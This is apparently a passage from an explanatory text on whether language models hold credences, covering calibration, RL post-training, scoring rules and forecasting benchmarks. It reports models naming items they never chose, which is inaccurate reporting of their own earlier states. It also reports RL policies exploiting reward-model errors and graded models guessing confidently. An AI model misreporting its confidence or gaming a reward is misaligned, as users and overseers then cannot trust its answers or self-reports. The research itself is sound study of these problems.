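A network may need an estimate of the facts to predict many different authors well. Such an estimate helps it predict both an expert, who tends to give the right answer, and a competent liar, who avoids it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how pretraining could reward such an estimate. They suppose that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. A network that recognizes one claim as false can then assign a higher probability to further falsehoods.

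They built a set of short texts, each making two claims such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Churchill was British". With probability $\rho$, both claims in a text were correct, and otherwise random answers replaced the correct ones. A network that has memorized the facts can check the first claim and use the result to predict the second. When there are very many possible answers, this reduces its average penalty on the second answer by

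$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) \text{ bits}.$$

If 80% of the texts are correct, the saving is about 0.72 bits. During training, small networks first memorized the facts and later developed hidden states that separated true texts from false ones. The networks also became more confident about the second answer when the first claim was true.

As evidence that false statements cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a minister did not resign, the resignation would be labeled "false", so the result is weak evidence that false statements cluster.

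In the experiment, the "true" answer was the one that appeared most often with a given subject, so a network trained this way would treat a myth as true if it were popular enough. Its estimate wouldn't depend on who is writing, but it might be an estimate of what people usually write.

If a network has its own estimate of a fact, the probability it gives to that fact in an arbitrary text is weak evidence of that estimate. The estimate should show more clearly when the text suggests a careful and informed writer. It could also show in what the network predicts after someone in the text makes a claim, since a claim the network takes to be false should lower the probability it gives to the next one being right. Probes might also find the estimate in the hidden states. Some mistakes are informative too. Marks and colleagues point out that when a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C,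 either the author wanted the character to be wrong or the author doesn't know better. If a network makes the same mistake in every role, including the most expert one, the network itself probably lacks the knowledge.

Sometimes the output reflects the model's uncertainty more than any author's. Suppose a stranger's blog post breaks off after "I was born in the month of". The stranger knows the answer, so each possible author would write one month with a probability near 1. If the model gives each month about 1/12, the spread comes entirely from not knowing who the author is. A well-informed reader would have the same credences about the stranger's birth month. But if the model is making up a character as it goes along, the same 1/12 isn't a credence, and neither is an even split between heads and tails for an invented coin toss.

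### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate such a case with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chatbot asked to think of an object typically doesn't fix on one, but gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of this demonstration and compares it to physicist John Wheeler's variant of the game, in which the object emerges from the questions.

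Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, turned the game into an experiment. They gave a model a list of ten numbers or ten entities and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked the questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model, only in the copy, which item it had chosen, then continued the original game without this question. They set the temperature to 0 for the four models below, so random sampling of the replies could not explain changes in the items they named.

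| Model | Turns on which the item changed: numbers | Turns on which the item changed: entities | Games with contradictory answers: numbers | Games with contradictory answers: entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

Each of these models changed its item at least once in 95% or more of its games. GPT-4o changed its item in every game but never contradicted itself, so consistent answers were not evidence of a fixed choice. Versions that reason before replying still changed their item on 11% to 71% of turns. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could avoid the problem by writing its choice in a private note that it can reread. Luo and colleagues report that models did keep to a choice that appeared in their context. The models tested date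 from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers also trained a model with 14 billion parameters to keep its reported choice close to its first report. After training, it changed its reported choice on 14% of turns, down from 37%. However, its answers to the questions were contradictory in every game, both before and after training. So even after training, the item it named doesn't seem to have guided its answers.

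Luo and colleagues call the model's distribution over the ten items its belief state. But if the model hasn't chosen an item, the distribution can't be right or wrong about its choice, and is only a forecast of what the model will say. The capital of France, by contrast, doesn't depend on any choice by the model. The experiment is therefore little evidence against stable credences about facts that a model learned in training. It is better evidence against trusting what models report about their own earlier states, since a model that names an item it never chose might also report a level of confidence it didn't have.

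### Which entity would hold the credence?

A credence must belong to something, which could be the network's fixed parameters, the persona or the single conversation. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarized 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, then judged, under each persona and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written each summary. The probability that it answered "Me" depended on the persona. That answer would always be correct if "me" refers to the parameters, because one network wrote every summary, but usually wrong if "me" refers to the persona.

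The parameters are the best candidate for what holds a network's credences about facts learned in training, provided the same estimate influences what the network writes in many roles. Andreas's encyclopedia shows that a network can work without such an estimate, and Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment shows that it can form one. But parameters don't change during use, so they can't hold a credence about something a user has just mentioned.

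Marks and colleagues' choice, the Assistant, has the advantage that its apparent beliefs explain what users see. Unlike Sherlock Holmes, an assistant can do things in the real world, such as send an email, which weakens the objection that its beliefs are as fictional as his. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role play has real effects, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing a character who acts for itself begins to look moot. A more serious problem is that the same Assistant appears in millions of conversations at once. If one user says that a meeting is on Tuesday and another says it is on Wednesday, the Assistant has no single credence about the day.

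That favors assigning credences to the conversation, since it contains the evidence. But a conversation can contain several characters. A model can write a debate in which a believer is 90% sure that people use only a tenth of their brains and a skeptic is 10% sure, and it has to keep track of both. If we assign credences to the whole conversation, we get two incompatible ones for the same proposition. It makes more sense to assign them to a persona within a conversation. The network may also have a third estimate of its own, which determines who wins the debate.

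## What do output probabilities mean after reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model trained this way is a policy whose actions are the tokens it writes, and training raises the probability of actions that earn a high reward. The trained probabilities describe how often the model will give an answer, which can differ greatly from how likely the answer is to be right. Similarly, a doctor whose credence in a bacterial infection is 0.6 may prescribe antibiotics 100% of the time.

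### How the reward changes the probabilities

When a second model predicts human ratings and those predictions serve as the reward, the policy may learn to exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the assistant as it was before this stage of training. For a given prompt, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a search for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

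$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $y$ is a reply, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. The first term is the policy's average reward. The KL term is Tomov and colleagues' measure of the gap between two distributions, here with natural logarithms. The positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

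This problem has an exact solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives for $\beta = 1$ and *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives for any $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. $\pi^*$ is the best policy because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z$, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of 0, which happens when $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$.

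Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the evidence gives A a 60% chance of being right. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so their expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.05, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{(0.6 - 0.4)/0.05} = 1.5 \times e^4 \approx 82.$$

The trained model answers A about 98.8% of the time, although the evidence favors A by only 60 to 40. With $\beta$ at 0.2 the figure would be 80.3%, and with $\beta$ at 1 it would be 64.7%. So the developer's choice of $\beta$ changes the probability even when the evidence stays the same.

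The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, but that doesn't make 98.8% a credence, because the update uses no evidence about whether A is true. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as the prior, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that the reward then serves as the log-likelihood. The "evidence" in this update is the assumption that the model behaves optimally. In the example, the reference probabilities already reflect everything known about A, and the reward then multiplies the odds by 55. Someone who updated a belief that way would be counting the same evidence again, with extra weight.

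Real training rarely reaches this solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Some developers omit the penalty, in which case the best policy is to answer A every time.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI plotted the probability GPT-4 gave to the answer options against how often those options were right. The two matched closely for the pretrained model but much less closely after post-training.

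On a separate set of exams, OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how GPT-4 spread probability across the answers more than which questions it could answer. In the example above, A is also the most likely answer both before and after training. GPT-4 is now an old model. OpenAI also published few details of its training, so we can't tell from the plots alone which part of post-training caused the change.

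*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The first was only pretrained. The second was also trained on examples of good replies, with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. The third was then trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better and aims at the same solution as the formula above. The researchers pooled answers by meaning and found that the first two versions were better calibrated, while the third was significantly miscalibrated. Learning to reply like an assistant was therefore not enough to cause the miscalibration, at least in this model.

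### Falling entropy

Many developers now train models on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems, and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The entropy of its next-token distributions dropped rapidly to a low level. They attributed the drop mainly to the algorithm repeatedly raising the probability of tokens in replies that scored above the average for the same problem.

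The fall in entropy doesn't seem to come mainly from the model having learned more. The average token probability rose in wrong solutions as well as right ones, and the gap between them narrowed. Jin and colleagues strengthened both effects by adding a small reward for low entropy, and weakened them by rewarding high entropy. When they kept entropy near its original level in another run, accuracy on a set of competition problems still rose, and it ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. So the model could improve without concentrating its probability on fewer tokens.

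*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports a later example in which a search agent's entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The guide describes a loop in which rewarding successful actions makes the agent try fewer alternatives, which leaves it fewer chances to discover better ones. An agent can stop trying alternatives without evidence that they are worse.

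Researchers often describe low entropy as confidence. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), for example, states that lower entropy indicates "higher confidence". The term is harmless when it means only that the model rarely varies what it writes, but it can mislead readers into thinking that the model has become surer of the answer.

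### Can a different temperature undo the damage?

If training only sharpens the probabilities, a higher temperature might restore them. In the example, a temperature of about 10.9 turns 98.8% back into 60%. The same temperature works less well on a question where the evidence favors one answer by 90 to 10. Training with the same $\beta$ makes the model almost certain of that answer, and the higher temperature lowers its probability to 84% instead of 90%. This is still a large improvement, but the example assumes that the reference model was calibrated and that the reward depended only on truth. If raters also reward a confident tone or a pleasant style, the probabilities will reflect those preferences too.

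Tests on real models show that calibration can be partly restored. They usually measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is perfect. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained with DPO had an error of 0.195. Adjusting the temperature reduced it to 0.113, and further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024.

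The same limitation appears when researchers rescale stated confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced the error of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on one dataset from 0.329 to 0.136, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.031. Both methods work on the log-odds of the confidence, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can't move a confidence across 50%. If a model writes 90% for claims that are true 40% of the time, temperature scaling can only bring the 90% down towards 50%. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can reach 40%. The average squared error after temperature scaling was 0.251, almost exactly what a model would get by writing 50% every time.

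Neither method can restore a distinction that training has removed. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its answers to an easy and a hard yes-or-no question, any rescaling will change both probabilities by the same amount. The narrowing gap that Jin and colleagues found is therefore more serious than the general rise in probability.

### What different rewards teach

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the best strategy is to answer every question, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests behind popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers who train or select models to do well on such tests therefore encourage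 guessing.

This kind of grading also doesn't reward a model for matching its answer probabilities to its credences. As in Wagner and Abend's argument about guessing, the model does best by always giving the more likely answer, which is A in the example above.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. A scoring rule grades a probability $q$ once the truth is known, and it is proper if someone with a credence of $p$ gets the best expected score by reporting $q = p$. One example is the Brier score, the rule behind the forecast payments that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss. It is $(q - a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. The expected score is

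$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q - p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is smallest when $q = p$. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also proper, so overstating a token's probability doesn't lower the model's expected penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a model's stated confidence. The model reasons about a question, writes an answer and then writes a confidence $q$. With $a$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

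$$a - (q - a)^2.$$

The model does best by answering A and writing "60%". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. Giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0 would make the Brier penalty 0, but the total reward would also be 0.

Not every proper rule works here. If we replace the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one, answering A honestly earns

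$$0.6 + 0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.07,$$

and the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with the Brier score and with other bounded rules that meet a further condition.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed so that the evidence was often incomplete. They then tested the calibration of its stated confidence on similar questions and on six other datasets:

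| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37. This equals the gap between its accuracy of 63% and a confidence of 100%, as we would expect if it gave confidence near 100% almost every time. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. On the original type of question, its calibration error was still lower than the pretrained model's, probably because its accuracy had risen towards its inflated confidence. The Brier reward made the stated confidence much more accurate with almost no loss of right answers, though it was still quite inaccurate on unfamiliar questions.

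The training algorithm can also make a model's probabilities miscalibrated, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict random yes-or-no outcomes, using a logarithmic reward with each of three algorithms. PPO and RLOO produced calibrated probabilities, but GRPO produced highly overconfident ones. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

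Dividing by the standard deviation can push a model towards overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains two replies, "80%" and "90%". If the event happens, "90%" scores better by 0.12. If it doesn't, "90%" scores worse by 0.69. On average, then, "80%" scores better. But with only two replies, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them the same size in both cases. Since "90%" scores better four times out of five, training then favors it. Damani and colleagues also used GRPO, but in a modified form.

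### Willingness to answer

A model's decision to answer depends on a threshold as well as on its confidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. It is better described as a guess rate, because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. The following rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

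| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These differences don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has higher credences in its wrong answers than Argon does. Two models could each have a credence of 0.3 in their best answer to every question on a test. If one always answers and the other answers only when its credence is above one half, the first has a guess rate of 100% and the second 0%, although their credences are the same.

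Models with very different guess rates can also get similar overall scores. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right with a guess rate of 51%, while Argon got 50% right with a guess rate of 15%. Astra therefore answered about 19% of all the questions wrong, and Argon about 7.5%. The overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Astra scored 43 and Argon 42. Guess rates can also change quickly between models from one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a guess rate of 92%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was only modestly more accurate.

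A low guess rate can still be evidence that a model distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. On the current version of the test, Argon got 48% of the questions right and about 2% wrong, so about 96% of its answers were right. If it had chosen which questions to answer at random, it would have to be able to answer about 96% of the whole test correctly, but the most accurate model got only 68% right. Something in Argon must therefore separate the questions it can answer from many of those it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra may have an equally good signal and a lower threshold for answering.

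### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the probability of the final answer even harder to interpret. If the reasoning ends with "so the capital must be Canberra", the model has only to repeat the name, and "Canberra" may have a probability of 0.99 however doubtful the earlier steps were. If $c$ is a chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

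$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of reasoning lead to Canberra and 40% lead to Sydney, and that the model always gives the answer its reasoning reached. The answer token then has a probability near 1 in every run, but the probability of "Canberra" across all the chains is 0.6. Agreement among sampled answers estimates the second probability. Reinforcement learning may have changed that probability too, because the policy it trains also generates the reasoning.

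Damani and colleagues found that, in the model they had rewarded only for right answers, the average probability of the answer tokens had a calibration error of 0.36. They attribute this to the model committing to an answer while it reasons. However, on the original type of question, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than any other signal they tested, scoring 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The confidence of the model trained with the Brier reward scored 0.69. Small differences between probabilities near 1 can therefore help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though the probabilities are far too high to be accurate credences.

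### Training for truth

None of this shows that reinforcement learning removes a model's credences. Hofweber and colleagues hold almost the opposite view, that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs to a model only once it has been trained for truth. If they are right, a pretrained model has no beliefs, so its calibrated probabilities aren't credences. After training for truth, the model may have credences, but its output probabilities, the easiest way to measure them, may no longer match those credences.

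Whether training for truth would produce *degrees* of belief depends on the reward. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model can maximize its reward by identifying the answer most likely to be right, without distinguishing a 60% chance from a 90% chance. A penalty for wrong answers makes it useful to distinguish chances above some threshold from those below it. A proper scoring rule makes every difference in probability affect the reward, so it most strongly favors a graded internal state. That state would appear in what the model writes, not in its token probabilities, because a model with 60% confidence should write "60%" every time.

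## Is good calibration evidence that a model has credences?

A model that is right about 80% of the time when it assigns an answer a probability of 80% seems to know how likely it is to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) argues that a model with calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows. How strong this argument is depends on what calibration measures and what else could produce it.

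### Calibration and resolution

To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort a model's answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. For each bin they plot the share of right answers against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $p_k$ and a share $o_k$ of right answers, then

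$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert o_k - p_k \rvert.$$

The Brier score, averaged over a set of answers, contains more information. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

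Here $\bar{o}$ is the overall share of right answers. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between the bins, which means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on $\bar{o}$.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara give identical answers to a quiz that is half history and half chemistry. They get 90% of the history questions right and 30% of the chemistry questions, or 60% overall. Ann says she is 60% confident in every answer. Ben says he is 90% confident in his history answers and 30% confident in his chemistry answers, and Cara says 99% and 60%.

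| | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.195 | 0.049 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.199 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence contains no information about any particular answer. Cara gets a better Brier score than Ann despite being badly calibrated, because Cara's confidence separates the two subjects as well as Ben's does.

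Ann's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. On a quiz with only chemistry questions, her calibration error would be 0.30. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* makes the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence signal on a particular set of questions, and that good calibration on the whole set does not guarantee good calibration on any part of it.

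### Evidence that models can estimate their own accuracy

Anyone who knew Ann's average could produce her numbers without reading the quiz, but to produce his, Ben needs some way to tell the questions he can answer from those he can't. Similarly, if a model's confidence is calibrated at several levels, on questions that played no part in adjusting it, then something in the model must vary with its chance of being right, as credences in its answers would.

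Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to answers were not well calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them only pretrained. When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were close to its accuracy. Answering with a letter avoids splitting the probability among different phrasings of the same answer.

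Calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because the models chose it too rarely. A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them with one another, but it has to judge each one separately to know that none is right. Having a credence in each option would also require judging them separately.

Kadavath and colleagues developed P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked in a new prompt whether its own answer is true. They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, math word problems and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer. Showing the model five of its own attempts first also helped on questions with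 short answers.

Adding examples improved the models' calibration more than their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Apparently, the models already had information about which answers were right and learned from the examples which probabilities to attach to it.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested whether calibration carries over to different questions. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3's typical accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the new questions, so repeating its confidence from training would have been far too pessimistic. It was still underconfident, but its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant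 confidence chosen to fit the training problems. On multiplication and division, however, it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153).

More recent training methods reward calibration directly, like the Brier reward of Damani and colleagues, which reduced calibration error to 0.03 on familiar questions. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar penalty to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that require several steps. Its calibration error on those questions fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On trivia, which was not part of this training, it fell from 0.190 to 0.039, but on another unfamiliar dataset it hardly changed (0.147 to 0.139). The model had learned more than which percentages to write. When the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead, its labels also separated right from wrong answers better than those of the untrained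 model.

### Forecasting real events

A model may look calibrated on a quiz because it remembers which questions people find easy. Questions about the future are a better test because, as the research group Epoch AI notes, the model can't have seen the outcomes in training.

Without outside information, models do only slightly better than Ann. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and no way to search for news. On events resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, stating the average frequency every time would score 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so their resolution exceeded their reliability term by only 0.024 to 0.033. Some of these models' training data extended past June 2025, so memory may have contributed to this advantage. More recent models may do better.

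Systems that can search for information are much more accurate. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best model on the ForecastBench test still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a separate contest, a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant gap (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

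Accurate forecasts like these require both calibration and resolution, but they may not reveal a model's credences. The leading system on ForecastBench combines forecasts from several models, and another model analyzes their reasoning to produce the final number. That number may not match the credence of any model involved.

Forecasters on ForecastBench may also get their accuracy from market prices. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and the standard prompts for these include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than the price they were shown, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored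 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Dominus cautions that a forecast can resemble the price without being copied from it.

One way to test whether language models have independent information is to combine their forecasts with an external forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) did this for 4,974 questions. The best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the external forecast's 0.076, but the combination scored 0.073. If the models had contributed only a noisier version of the external forecast, adding them should not have helped. The gain is small, but it is better evidence that models have something like credences about the events than a good score that could come from copying a price.

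### Imitation and rescaling

Lin and colleagues raised the objection that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, though they thought it unlikely that GPT-3 was doing so. GPT-3 was better than most people at a computer security quiz but much worse at problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so confidence copied from a person would not have matched its accuracy. This suggests testing for imitation with questions on which a model's errors differ from people's.

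GPT-3 could still have used a simple rule, such as giving lower confidence for larger numbers. Lin and colleagues fitted a rule based only on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the rule's squared error was 0.05 higher than that of GPT-3's stated confidence, but on questions with several right answers it was only 0.007 higher. The training labels also encouraged such rules, because each label was GPT-3's measured accuracy on a whole type of problem. An answer of 100 to "10 × 10" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication.

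A rule of this kind would count against the claim that GPT-3 was reporting a private sense of doubt about each answer, but it wouldn't show that GPT-3 had no credence. A person who thinks "I usually get these wrong" and becomes less confident has a real credence, based on evidence about their own record. To tell whether GPT-3 had such a credence or merely wrote a suitable number, we would have to know whether its estimate affected anything else it did.

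Calibration can also come entirely from the researchers. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, simple adjustments after training can calibrate any predictor. Suppose we group questions by length, measure how often a model answers each group correctly, and attach that percentage to every answer in the group. The percentages would be calibrated on similar questions, even though we used no information from inside the model.

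The same procedure would turn Cara's numbers into Ben's by replacing every "99%" with "90%" and every "60%" with "30%". This would reduce her reliability term to 0 but leave her resolution at 0.09. Someone with an answer key can therefore calibrate any signal by rescaling it this way, but doing so can't add resolution, so resolution is better evidence about the model. It must still exceed the resolution we could get from the question alone, since longer questions may be harder, in which case length would provide some resolution.

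### Calibrated about text, wrong about the world

Token probabilities can be calibrated in a system that plainly has no credences. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each token from the previous two. Its token probabilities are naturally calibrated, but its output is mostly gibberish.

They therefore define calibration over statements instead of tokens. Their definition still compares the model with text. Statements that the model writes with probability of about $z$ should, on average, each make up about a share $z$ of real text. They prove that a model can meet this standard and still write many falsehoods, even if its training text contains no errors.

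The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of birthday statements in further text from the same source would be new to the model. A calibrated model therefore has to give new birthday statements a total probability of about 20%. But it can't tell which of them are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In general,

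$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}.$$

One of the small terms shrinks as the training set grows, and the other is small when false statements far outnumber true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". The bound doesn't predict exact rates. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the size of each factor's effect varied considerably with the type of model and data. The bound also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times in the training text.

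This result weakens the inference from calibrated text to credences about the world, because a model can be calibrated in this sense without distinguishing true new statements from false ones. But a model that states falsehoods may still have accurate credences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, though his birthday is in the autumn. A model that gave every date a probability of 1/365 would almost always answer wrongly, yet 1/365 would be a reasonable credence in each date. Its mistake would be to state a date when it could have declined to answer.

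### An audit of five models

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the confidence signal with the lowest calibration error is also the most informative. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions, covering well-known facts, obscure facts, difficult factual questions, grade-school math and two levels of competition math. One signal was the model's stated confidence, chosen from five labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea", each assigned a fixed probability. The others were agreement among ten sampled answers and a probe of the hidden states.

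Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. This turned out to be false. The calibration errors were 0.043 for sampling agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, too close to tell apart statistically. But these figures came from different sets of questions, so Ghosh and colleagues also compared the signals on the 842 questions for which they had all three:

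| Signal | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
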